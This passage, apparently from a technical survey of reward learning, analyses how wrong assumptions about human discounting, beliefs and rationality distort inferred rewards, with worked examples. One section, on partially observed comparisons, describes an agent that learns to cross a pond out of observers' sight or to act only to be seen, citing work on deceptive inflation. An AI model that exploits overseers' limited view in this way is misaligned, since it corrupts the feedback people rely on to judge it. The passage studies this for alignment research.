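| x | Short route | Into the middle | Out of the middle | Long route's return at 0.9 | Long route's return at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.945 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | −8.95 | 0.945 | 0.14 |
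| −10 | 1 | −9 | 11.05 | 0.945 | 1.94 |

A person with a discount of 0.9 behaves identically under all three rewards, but at 0.99 the second reward favours the short route and the other two favour the long one. This environment offers only one real choice, so two rewards that favour opposite routes are at distance 1.

The proof uses the shaping term by itself as a reward function, R†. In the example with x = 1, R† is 0.9 for entering the middle state, −1 for leaving it and 0 for going straight to the end. At discount 0.9, both routes return 0 under R† and also under −R†, so the predicted behaviour is the same for both rewards. At 0.99, the long route returns −0.09 under R† and 0.09 under −R†, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable R† exists in every environment that the theorem covers.

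Measuring the distance between the true and the inferred reward requires a discount, which must differ from the person's or the learner's because those two are different. If it differs from the person's, there are two rewards at distance 1 under which the person behaves identically, so no human model can guarantee an error below 0.5, as shown earlier. If it differs from the learner's, there are two rewards at distance 1 for which the learner's model predicts the same behaviour, so identification fails for every ε below 1.

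This second failure also affects what the learner infers, because if one reward fits the data, so does that reward plus any multiple of R†, and a large enough multiple outweighs the rest of the reward. Suppose the learner in the example assumes a discount of 0.901 when the person's is 0.9. The rewards that fit the data then give the long route a return of about 0.944 + 0.001x at the person's discount. An x of 1,000 raises this to 1.94 and reverses the preference. With a smaller error in the discount, reversing the preference takes a larger x, but the theorem sets no limit on x.

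The first failure occurs whatever discount rate the learner assumes. Even with the person's exact rate, the learner cannot determine how the policies would rank at a different one.

### Restricting the reward

Hong and colleagues reach a much milder conclusion about the same error. They represent short-sightedness as a maximum-entropy demonstrator whose discount γ* differs from the learner's γ̃, and bound the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one:

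average KL ≤ 2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest absolute reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the squared reward error is at most a constant times this divergence, so the bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount.

The bound is loose when people look far ahead. Hong and colleagues' gridworlds have five actions and a true goal reward of 3, and the learner assumes a discount of 0.98. If the demonstrator's discount is 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500, which hardly constrains a goal reward known to lie between 1 and 4.

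One can derive a sharper bound for small errors. If every state has the same number of actions, the wrong discount changes the relevant Q-values by at most D = R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)), apart from a constant that does not affect the policy. The KL divergence is then at most D²/2, so the bound on the unsquared reward error shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount.

In the experiment, Hong and colleagues lowered the demonstrator's discount factor step by step from 0.98. More short-sighted demonstrators settled more often for the nearby waypoint instead of the distant goal. The policy divergence grew in line with the bound, and small divergences came with small errors in the inferred goal reward.

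The bad cases in Skalse and Abate's theorem cannot occur here because the learner can adjust only the goal reward, and adding a multiple of R† would require putting rewards on the intermediate moves. More generally, strong log-concavity rules out such additions because they would leave the likelihood unchanged.

The six-cell grid from earlier shows how mild the error then becomes. As in the example of a wrong β, the learner uses choices at S to infer only the puddle penalty, whose true value is 3. This time it has the correct β but assumes a discount of 0.9. It infers a penalty of 2.86 if the walker's discount is 0.89, 2.35 if it is 0.85, and only 1.14 if it is 0.7. A short-sighted walker takes the puddle path to reach the goal sooner, and the learner attributes this to a low puddle penalty. Choices at E give the right penalty whatever the discount, because the routes through the puddle and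 through F both take two moves to reach the goal.

A limit on the size of rewards also helps. In the three-state example, if no reward can exceed 10 in absolute value, x can be at most about 11. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.901 instead of 0.9 then misjudges the long route by about 0.01, too little to reverse a preference of 0.055. The compactness argument for small changes in behaviour extends to this case. If rewards are bounded and the person is not close to indifferent, the worst-case STARC distance at the person's discount shrinks to zero as the error in the assumed discount does.

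Skalse and Abate themselves suggest restricting the rewards, but they warn that the restricted set must contain the true one.

A learner can also avoid the problem by always returning, among the rewards that fit, the one that gives 0 for the best action in each state and the optimal advantage for every other action. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, this reward is the same whichever discount the learner assumes. It also ranks all policies correctly at the person's own discount, because it differs from the true reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution. But its values depend on the old environment. In the example, it gives −0.055 for entering the middle state, and would still do so if the reward at the end of the long route doubled.

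### People who discount hyperbolically

So far, the person and the learner's model of them have both discounted exponentially and differed only in the rate. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example with k = 1. A person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

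*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes three ways that someone whose preferences change over time can plan. In its gym example, buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefit one step later 30, and going home 0. Rewards t steps away are divided by 1 + kt, with k = 1. At the outset, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, but at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they don't buy the membership.

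A Boltzmann learner that assumes exponential discounting observes a naive person with β = 1, who buys the membership 73 per cent of the time and then exercises only 27 per cent of the time. The learner is given that going home has a reward of 0. It infers from the choices at the gym that going home is better than exercising, so it can explain the purchase only by a positive reward for paying the fee. It infers a reward of +1, whatever exponential discount it assumes, when the true reward is −1. If it is also given that the benefit has a reward of 30 and assumes a discount factor of 0.99, it infers a reward of −30.7 for exercising, when the true reward is −16.

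Evans and colleagues instead infer a person's preferences together with how they discount. Their learner allows for people who don't discount, as well as naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, with various values of k and amounts of noise. In one example, a person walks towards a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation when passing a doughnut shop. Over three trips, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Their learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, whereas a learner that assumed no time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

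A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it rises if the learner's prior gives very noisy behaviour a low probability. Three trips are too few to tell whether someone gave in to temptation or simply likes doughnuts. In an experiment with 120 people, giving in to temptation was the most popular explanation of a similar detour, but the participants had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. The experiment shows that people readily make such inferences, but it doesn't show that the inferences are correct.

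Even if the learner models the person's hyperbolic discounting correctly, demonstrations do not determine what a more patient agent should do. Skalse and Abate prove this for all three types of planner, in nearly every environment where each task ends within a fixed number of steps. Unless the person's weight for a one-step delay equals γ, every reward function has another that produces the same demonstrations but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ. With k = 1 that weight is 0.5, far below the discount factors of 0.9 or more used in the examples so far. Skalse and Abate leave the case where the learner assumes the wrong discount function to future work.

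### Comparisons and the length of the segment

In a comparison of partial returns, the discount matters only within the segment. The first reward in a segment always has a weight of 1, so comparisons of single moves do not depend on the discount at all. (If people judge segments by regret instead, the discount matters even for a single move.) With longer segments, the possible error grows. The table gives the largest amount by which a segment's return can change if the learner discounts at 0.99 and the person at 0.95:

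| Moves in the segment | Largest change, in multiples of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 21 |
| 100 | 44 |
| No limit | 80 |

These figures assume the maximum reward on every move, which is the worst case for a single return. In a comparison of two equally long segments, a reward that both contain on every move cancels, but differences in timing distort the inferred reward. Suppose one kind of event always happens on the first of ten moves and another always on the last. The learner infers the right value for the first event, but only 69 per cent of the true value for the second. If it does not discount at all, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, it infers 63 per cent. Cutting the segments at varied points reduces this bias, because each event then falls early in some segments and late in others.

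Varying the segment lengths also makes the error detectable, which is a large advantage over demonstrations. Once the learner has inferred the rewards from single moves, it can infer the weight of the second move from a two-move segment. If the first move has a reward of 0, the second has a reward of 1.05 and the person values the pair at 0.945, then the discount is 0.9. A learner with the discount fixed at 0.99 cannot fit all the answers.

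Hyperbolic discounting can be detected in a similar way. In the gym example, the person values exercise and its benefit at −1 when the clip starts at the gym, which would imply an exponential discount of 0.5. At that discount, the clip that starts with buying the membership would be worth −1.5, but the person values it at 1. The single moves still reveal the true rewards of −1, −16 and 30.

### Whole trajectories

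Comparisons lose this protection if people judge only whole trajectories. The following derivation extends the theorem to this case. Suppose the person and the learner both follow the logistic model with a known β but different discount factors, both below 1. Suppose also that each comparison shows two infinite trajectories from the same start, and that actions make a difference somewhere in the environment.

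As with the complete paths on the grid, shaping at discount γ then changes every return by −Φ(start), which cancels in every comparison. The table of answers therefore stays the same under potential shaping at the model's own discount. The theorem's proof uses no other property of the human model. R† and −R† again produce identical answers at one discount and have opposite policy orderings at another, so the logistic model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The same holds for finite trajectories that run to the end of the task, if Φ is 0 there.

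Comparisons of whole trajectories are still better than demonstrations at revealing the discount when a state can recur. The person may then see the same move early in one trajectory and late in another, and the learner can infer the discount from the difference in the move's weight. A learner that assumes the wrong discount will usually find that no reward fits the comparisons. But even with the right discount, it can't tell how the policies rank at any other discount without comparisons in which shaping does not cancel, such as those between single moves.

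### One choice in both sources

The choice between 1 now and 1.05 a step later shows what the learner infers from each source. Let the person have a discount of 0.9 and β = 20, and let the learner know β, the immediate reward of 1 and the reward of 0 for the waiting move. It assumes a discount of 0.99 and has to infer the later reward:

| Data | What the person does | Inferred later reward |
|---|---|---|
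| Demonstration | Takes 1 now, 75% | 0.955 |
| Comparison, each reward at its own delay | Prefers 1 now, 75% | 0.955 |
| Comparison, both rewards immediate | Prefers 1.05, 73% | 1.05 |
| Comparison, both rewards one step later | Prefers 1.05, 71% | 1.045 |

When the two rewards keep their own delays, a comparison is as misleading as a demonstration. In both, the learner mistakes impatience for a lower opinion of the later reward. When the delays are equal, the wrong discount can only change the size of the gap between the rewards, so the learner always ranks them correctly. A researcher designing comparisons can make the delays equal, but a demonstrator standing at the start cannot, because the larger reward comes later in the environment.

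### The discount for later use

Even a perfectly inferred reward does not determine which discount an agent should use to optimise it. With the correct values of 1 and 1.05, an agent with a discount of 0.9 takes the immediate reward, as the person does, while an agent with a discount of 0.99 waits for the larger one.

With demonstrations, the safest discount to optimise with is the one the learner assumed, at least in the same environment. A Boltzmann learner that fits the data exactly reproduces the person's optimal advantages, so its best action in every state is also best by the person's standards. In the example, the inferred value of 0.955 and the discount of 0.99 give a return of 0.945 for waiting, which is what the person thinks waiting is worth. The errors in reward and discount cancel for the optimal policy, but they can still change the ranking of other policies, because later mistakes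 count for more at a discount of 0.99 than at 0.9.

They no longer cancel if the delays change. Suppose the later reward takes three steps to arrive, and the alternative is an immediate reward of 0.85. The person values waiting at 0.77 and so takes the 0.85, but the agent values waiting at 0.93 and so waits.

Whether the agent should copy the person's impatience depends on whether the impatience is part of what they want. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests that an adviser may properly correct such inconsistencies. But someone who needs the money today has a good reason to take the smaller sum. Comparisons between outcomes at equal delays let a designer decide separately whether to copy the impatience, because they show how much the person values each outcome without committing the agent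 to the person's discount.

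## Wrong account of what the human believes about the environment

People choose actions based on what they expect them to do, and they can be wrong. Suppose a novice pilot wants to land a spacecraft on a pad to the right. The pilot underestimates the craft's inertia, fires the sideways engine too weakly and crashes short of the pad. A learner that assumes the pilot understands the craft will infer that the pilot wanted to land at the crash site.

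The Q-values behind a demonstration depend on the transition function that the demonstrator believes in. The learner has to guess what that is, and most learners simply assume that the person's beliefs are correct. (Unless a named source gives them, the algebra and worked figures below are again derivations.)

### Reward moved between next states

Skalse and Abate study human models whose predictions stay the same under S'-redistribution, including the optimality, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models. They prove that no such model is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 in STARC distance if the learner attributes to the person a transition function that differs from the one they act on, even slightly and for only one action in one state.

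They illustrate the theorem with an action that has two possible outcomes, to which we can add numbers. A walker can stay on the bank of a frozen pond, with a reward of 0, or cross it. Crossing safely has a reward of 2 and falling through the ice has a reward of −3. The walker believes that the ice holds 90 per cent of the time, but it really holds only half the time. With β = 1, the walker crosses 82 per cent of the time, and would do the same under any of these rewards:

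| Safe crossing | Fall | Value of crossing at 90% | Value of crossing at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | −12 | 1.5 | −4.5 |

A learner that knows the real odds, and assumes that the walker does too, infers that crossing is worth 1.5 at those odds. An agent with this reward crosses, although the true value of crossing is −0.5. As with a wrong discount rate, an agent trained on a Boltzmann learner's reward copies the person's most frequent action in every state, including their systematic mistakes. An impatient person may want the agent to copy them, but this walker, who has the odds wrong, would rather be stopped.

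Even if the learner knows the walker's belief, it learns only that crossing is worth 1.5 at 90 per cent. Every row of the table fits that value, so the learner cannot tell whether crossing is a good idea at 50 per cent. The proof follows the same pattern as the one for the discount rate. A reward of 1 for a safe crossing and −9 for a fall is worth 0 on average at 90 per cent and −4 at 50 per cent, and the learner can add any multiple of it without changing the predicted behaviour.

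If the believed and real probabilities of a safe crossing differ by e, the walker misjudges the value of crossing by e times the gap between the rewards for a safe and an unsafe crossing. An error of one percentage point changes the value by 1 only if the gap is 100. As with the discount rate, limiting the size of the rewards therefore limits the harm from a small error.

Skalse and Abate also give a less artificial example, a gridworld whose edges wrap around. The demonstrator acts as if the floor is slippery, so that, for example, a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The floor is actually dry, and each step goes in the intended direction. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. A second gives −1 for moving straight right, 2 for the rightward diagonals, 1 for moving straight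 left and −2 for the leftward diagonals. On a slippery floor, both give an average of 1 for stepping right and −1 for stepping left, so they produce the same demonstrations. On the dry floor, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

The problem remains even if the reward depends only on the state and action, so that no reward can be moved between next states. Suppose that both outcomes of crossing the pond lead to further moves. Potential shaping can subtract k from the reward for every move that leaves the far bank and add 0.9γk to the reward for crossing. These changes cancel if the ice holds 90 per cent of the time, but if it holds half the time, they raise the value of crossing by 0.4γk.

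### False beliefs in a restricted task

As with the discount rate, Hong and colleagues obtain a milder result by fitting only a few reward parameters. They bound the average KL divergence between the policies of two maximum-entropy demonstrators, one with the person's beliefs and one with the beliefs that the learner assumes:

average KL ≤ 2|A| R_max Δ_P / (1 − γ)²

Δ_P is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. Under strong log-concavity, this again bounds the squared reward error.

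The bound is very loose for far-sighted people. In the gridworlds described earlier, a move goes astray 30 per cent of the time. If the demonstrator believes the figure is 20 per cent, Δ_P is 0.2 and the bound is 15,000. The sharper argument from the previous section also applies here and gives a KL divergence of at most D²/2, where D = γR_max Δ_P/(1 − γ)². For very small errors, the bound on the unsquared reward error therefore shrinks in proportion to Δ_P.

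Hong and colleagues apply the bound to the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their control over random events. They model it by raising every transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If a move has a 10 per cent chance of going astray in each of three directions, a person with n = 2 believes the total chance of going astray is about 6 per cent instead of 30.

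The experiment directly lowered the demonstrators' believed chance of going astray. As this approached zero, they headed for the distant goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safe to reach. A learner that assumes the demonstrators know the true risk can explain this only by assigning the goal a higher value. In a simplified example, suppose the goal is worth 3 and a demonstrator reaches it 70 per cent of the time but expects to reach it 90 per cent of the time. The demonstrator values the attempt at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the learner infers that the goal is worth 2.7/0.7, or about 3.86.

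In one of the three layouts, both the reward error and the policy divergence rose much faster with the error in beliefs than they did in the other two. The effect of a false belief on behaviour therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. This makes sense, because a false belief about a part of the grid that nobody would visit anyway does no harm.

The simulated pilots trained for the Lunar Lander experiment overestimated how much each unit of engine power accelerates the craft, so they used too little power to reach a pad on the right. A pilot who thinks the engine is a quarter stronger than it is uses 80 per cent of the necessary power. In the time available, the craft covers 0.24 of the screen's width instead of 0.3, and a learner that assumes the pilot knows the engine's true strength places the pad at 0.24. Because the pad's position is the only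 unknown, the learner can misplace the pad but cannot infer that the pilot wants to crash.

### An algorithm for mismatched dynamics

A demonstrator can be right about their own environment and still mislead a learner that acts in a different one. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from an expert driving a car with different characteristics. They let the reward depend only on the state, since the right action for reaching a goal can differ between the two cars. Their learner looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert does.

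They compare the resulting policy, π₂, with the policy π₁ that the same method would learn from an expert in the learner's own environment. If J is the true expected return there, then

|J(π₁) − J(π₂)| ≤ γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where d is the difference between the two transition functions, measured like Δ_P. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns range from −10 to 10. A mismatch of 0.02 costs at most 1.8, but for a mismatch of 0.2 the bound is 18, nearly the whole range. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight.

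This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem. The bound concerns the return of one learned policy, which can be good even if the inferred reward ranks other policies badly. The bound also grows with R_max, which the theorem does not limit.

Sometimes no policy in the learner's environment can match the expert's state visits, for example because the learner's car cannot take a bend as fast. Viano and colleagues give an exact condition for when a match exists. They then propose an algorithm that chooses a policy for the worst case among all transition functions of the form

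αT_L + (1 − α)T'

where T_L is the learner's own transition function and T' can be anything. With α = 0.9, this allows differences of up to 0.2. (The paper equates this set with all transition functions within that distance, but some of those do not have the required form.) The algorithm treats the problem as a game against an opponent who interferes with the learner's moves, so it only needs access to the learner's environment.

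In experiments with finite and continuous tasks, the robust algorithm performed more stably under mismatch than the standard maximum-entropy method. The designer could instead estimate the expert's dynamics first, but the estimate is never exact, and Viano and colleagues suggest using their method as well. The designer still has to choose α without knowing the size of the mismatch. The method is also designed to find a policy that performs well, so it is less useful for learning what the demonstrator values.

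### Comparisons of visible rewards

A person who judges a clip by partial return only adds up the rewards they see, so a learner that is wrong about the person's beliefs about the environment still interprets their answers correctly.

Suppose the walker with β = 1 compares clips of pond crossings with a clip of someone staying on the bank. Whatever they believe about the ice, they prefer a safe crossing to staying on the bank 88 per cent of the time, and a fall 5 per cent of the time. The learner infers rewards of 2 for a safe crossing and −3 for a fall, then uses the real odds to calculate an expected reward of −0.5 for crossing. Its agent stays on the bank, as the walker would if they knew the odds. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not apply because, as shown earlier, segment comparisons can distinguish rewards that differ by S'-redistribution.

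The learner still needs an accurate transition function to plan, and the clips must include some falls. But false beliefs can still affect comparisons if people judge what would happen after a clip ends, see only part of what happened, or judge decisions instead of outcomes.

### Judging what happens after the clip

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy propose that people compare clips by their bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards they expect later to those in the clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model. For a clip that passes through states s₀, …, s_T, the bootstrapped return is

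Σ_{t<T} r(s_t) + V(s_T)

where V(s_T) is the reward the person anticipates from the last state onwards. The probability of preferring one clip is the usual logistic function of the difference. V depends on where the person thinks their actions lead, so false beliefs can change their answers.

On the six-cell grid, we discount the rewards as before, weight V by γⁿ after n moves, and again cut both paths from S after two moves. The puddle clip reaches the goal and is worth 6. The detour clip ends at E, from which a person with correct beliefs expects 9, so it is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. This person prefers the detour clip 78 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the Boltzmann walker sets out on the detour. A person who wrongly believes F is a dead end thinks the only way on from E is through the puddle, so they expect only 6 from E. For them the detour clip is worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, and they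 prefer the puddle clip 76 per cent of the time.

This false belief need not change the inferred policy ordering, even if the learner assumes plain partial return. If G is the partial return, we can write the bootstrapped return as

G + γⁿV(last state) = [G + γⁿV(last state) − V(first state)] + V(first state)

The part in brackets is the partial return after potential shaping with Φ = V. If both clips start in the same state, the last term cancels. The person then answers as if judging by partial return under the shaped reward, whether or not V is accurate. If the clips differ in length and the learner can fit any reward, it ranks all policies correctly. On the grid, it infers returns of 1.29 for the complete detour and 0 for the complete puddle path. The true returns are 7.29 and 6, so the inferred difference is correct.

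Restricting the reward class helped with demonstrations but does harm here, because the restricted class cannot express the shaping. Suppose the learner only has to infer the puddle penalty, as in earlier examples, and the true penalty is 3. The learner infers a penalty of 0.57 from the choices at S of a walker who believes F is a dead end, and 7.86 from the same person's comparisons of the two clips. Even if the person's beliefs are correct, the comparisons give 10.29, because the learner ignores the value of having reached E.

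Clips with different first states cause another problem, because V(first state) no longer cancels. A learner that assumes partial return then overvalues arriving at promising states, as in the earlier example where the agent walks back and forth between D and E. If the human has false beliefs, the agent is also drawn to states that only seem promising to the human.

The learner can avoid this by treating V as unknown and fitting it together with the reward. Marklund and Van Roy show that when people choose by bootstrapped return, a learner can infer their goals whatever their beliefs. For example, a clip that only shows E is worth V(E), while a clip of one move into E is worth the reward for that move plus γV(E). With enough comparisons of such clips, the learner can work out V and the rewards separately, given that V is 0 where the task ends. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating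 goals from beliefs may therefore require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations. I think this is right, since a demonstrator's choice only reveals reward and belief in combination.

### Seeing only part of what happened

Suppose people compare clips of a robot crossing the pond, and trees hide some of the crossings. Like the walker, they value a safe crossing at 2 and a fall at −3. If they believe that the ice holds 90 per cent of the time, they value every hidden crossing at 1.5, however it ended. A learner that assumes they saw everything therefore assigns a reward of 1.5 to both hidden successes and hidden falls. If the ice really holds half the time, the learned reward averages −0.5 for crossing in the open, 0 for staying on the bank and 1.5 for crossing behind the trees, so the agent learns to cross behind the trees.

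People can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the ice holds 90 per cent of the time but they believe it holds half the time. They then treat a hidden crossing as worth −0.5, although it is really worth 1.5. If the robot can also take a longer route in full view, with a reward lower by 1 because of the extra distance, the learned reward for this route is 0.5. This is higher than the −0.5 for the hidden crossing, so the robot takes the longer route just to be seen.

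In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) call the first effect deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the policy that looks best to such observers is not optimal, it must show at least one of these effects.

A learner that has a correct account of what the person saw and believed can avoid assigning a reward of 1.5 to hidden falls. But if every crossing is hidden, it learns only that 0.9 times the reward for success plus 0.1 times the reward for a fall equals 1.5. Comparisons are then as ambiguous as the demonstrations in the pond table. Some crossings in the open are enough to resolve the ambiguity.

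Zolnouri and Cayci examine a related error, in which the person's answers reflect correct beliefs about a hidden state but the learner's estimates of that state are wrong. The learner starts with a distribution over hidden states and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. An inexact model of the environment adds a new error at every update, and earlier errors carry over. Under the paper's conditions, the expected distance between the learner's distribution and the correct one after t steps is at most

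c (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ)

where distance means total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. The number c grows in proportion to the errors in the model's parameters. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap for observations.

The bound requires α to be below 1, so that old errors fade. For example, if κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the accumulated error never exceeds 2c. In an environment with deterministic moves, such as the six-cell grid, κ_P is 0 and the condition fails. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict in nearly deterministic environments.

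The error in the state estimates then distorts the features the learner uses to compute each clip's reward. If the average distance over T moves is ε and no feature vector is longer than B, the difference between two clips' feature totals shifts by at most 4TBε. This shift produces the mismatch term in the bound on reward error described earlier.

The last step of the argument depends only on the distance between the beliefs behind the person's answers and the beliefs the learner uses, so it also applies when the person has false beliefs and the learner assumes correct ones. In the first pond example, the person's probability of a safe hidden crossing differs from the real one by 0.4, and the two outcomes differ in reward by 5. The values that the person and the learner assign to a hidden crossing therefore differ by 0.4 × 5 = 2.

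### Judging the decision

People may also judge the decision to cross rather than its outcome. Someone who believes the ice holds 90 per cent of the time can then approve of a crossing even after seeing it end in a fall. Like a demonstration, such a judgement depends on Q-values, so the person's false beliefs affect the comparison even when the clip shows everything that happened.

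## Assuming the human is optimal, and misjudging the options they had

A walker with false beliefs about the ice still makes the best choice they can, given what they believe. But people also fail to choose what they value most, sometimes in systematic ways, and they can only choose among the options they notice. (Unless a named source gives them, the algebra and worked figures below are again derivations.)

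### A model with no room for mistakes

Optimality is the least forgiving of the three standard models of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no misspecification at all.

If the learned reward must rank all policies correctly, assuming the human is optimal fails even when the human is optimal. In each state, any non-empty set of actions can be the set of optimal actions, so an environment with |S| states and |A| actions allows only (2^|A| − 1)^|S| patterns of optimal behaviour. There are uncountably many policy orderings, so very different orderings must produce the same optimal behaviour.

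If the learned reward only has to give the right optimal policies, a learner that assumes the person is optimal and sees every optimal action succeeds when that assumption is correct. It can't be guaranteed to succeed otherwise. The learner takes the observed actions to be exactly the optimal ones, so it always infers the right optimal policies only if the person really is behaving optimally. By this standard, as described earlier, the Boltzmann model tolerates far more error.

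Skalse and Abate show that, unless the environment has only one state and two actions, there is an error threshold, measured in STARC distance, below which the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. This threshold can be high. In a single state with three actions, optimal behaviour reveals only which action is best. The first action is best under rewards close to (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) that break the tie in its favour, yet these rewards are about 0.87 apart. A learner that always guesses (1, 0, 0) when the first action is best keeps its error below 0.5, but more demonstrations cannot improve its guess.

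An optimality learner also interprets every mistake as a preference. Suppose it knows everything about the six-cell grid except the puddle penalty, whose true value is 3. Going down from S is worth 7.29, and going right is worth 9 minus the penalty, so the learner infers a penalty of at most 1.71 from a single recorded step into the puddle. If the walker goes down on other days, the learner concludes that both actions are optimal and the penalty is exactly 1.71, whether the walker goes down half the time or 99 per cent of the time.

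### Comparisons in which the better segment always wins

Under the corresponding model for comparisons, the human always chooses the better segment and may choose either one in a tie. The counting argument applies here too, because there are finitely many segments up to any given length and therefore finitely many possible tables of answers. In general, these tables cannot determine the policy ordering.

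Error-free comparisons still reveal more than optimal demonstrations do. In the single state, comparisons of single moves reveal the order of all three actions. If that order is first, second, third, a guess of (1, 0.5, 0) is within 0.26 of the truth. Longer clips narrow the possibilities further. If people add up rewards without discounting, a learner can ask them to compare ten moves of the middle action with mixtures of ten moves of the other two, and so locate the middle reward to within a tenth of the gap between the other two rewards.

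This precision requires every answer to be correct. Each answer rules out all rewards under which the losing segment has the higher return, so one wrong answer rules out the true reward, however many correct answers follow. If a person is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that fifty answers are all correct is 8 per cent. On the grid, a single preference for the complete puddle path over the complete detour implies a penalty of at most 1.71, just as the walker's stray step did. Later answers may contradict the wrong one and leave no reward that fits. That shows the model is wrong, but not which answer to discard.

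Under a Boltzmann model, a choice makes some rewards less likely but rules none out. Suppose the learner considers penalties of 1 and 3 equally likely and correctly assumes β = 1. One step into the puddle raises the probability of the lower penalty to 76 per cent, but if the walker then takes the detour three times, the probability of the higher penalty rises to 81 per cent. Answers about the two complete paths have the same effect. Under either error-free model, the learner rules out a penalty of 3 after the puddle choice and a penalty of 1 after the detour, and is left with no possible penalty.

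### Biases mistaken for noise

A Boltzmann model expects mistakes to be scattered, and rarer when they cost more. Real mistakes often follow a pattern. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such patterns by altering the Bellman update, the step by which a planner computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ]

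Each bias changes one part of this formula. Boltzmann noise replaces the maximum with a random choice that favours better actions. Optimism alters P to make good outcomes seem more likely. Another bias draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people perceive gains and losses. It makes perceived amounts grow more slowly than actual ones and can exaggerate losses. A further bias makes people care about the best moment of an experience instead of its total, and several forms of myopia make them neglect the distant future.

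Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. The learner saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better.

When the learner knew the person's exact bias, it often inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person. With 30 steps of behaviour, this was true for at least one strength of every bias except the one from prospect theory. Optimism helped most, followed by a distorted sense of control in which people treat possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

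Biased behaviour can be more informative because it varies more with the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far enough ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preference for speed. Short-sighted drivers did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they overtook by leaving the road. The table shows how much a learner that knew the planning horizon could infer:

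| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Similarity of a single estimate to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The last column is a cosine similarity and comes from a different inference algorithm. There were four possible rewards, so a learner that ignored the data would have a log loss of 1.386. The drivers with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing about their reward.

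Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments with one state and two actions, the reward can be inferred exactly from Boltzmann behaviour but not at all from rational behaviour. For example, suppose the first action is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the second is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first, but a Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time.

The benefit disappears if the learner assumes the wrong kind of bias. Treating everyone as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 hurt inference far more than any difference between the biases did, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the data. In a grid with two rewards, for instance, a myopic person went to the nearer one because the other was beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumed Boltzmann choice inferred that the nearer reward was not much smaller than the other. The learner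 often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or even the wrong form of myopia.

Part of the harm probably comes from overconfidence, because a learner that assumes a β of 10 gives too much weight to its misreadings. The evidence that biases help is limited, because all the people were simulated and the statistical test used the most favourable strength of each bias. Nobody knows whether real people's biases are of the kind and strength that help.

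### Demonstrators who teach

Some demonstrators deliberately depart from optimal behaviour because they know someone is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is safer to assume that people are teaching or just doing the task.

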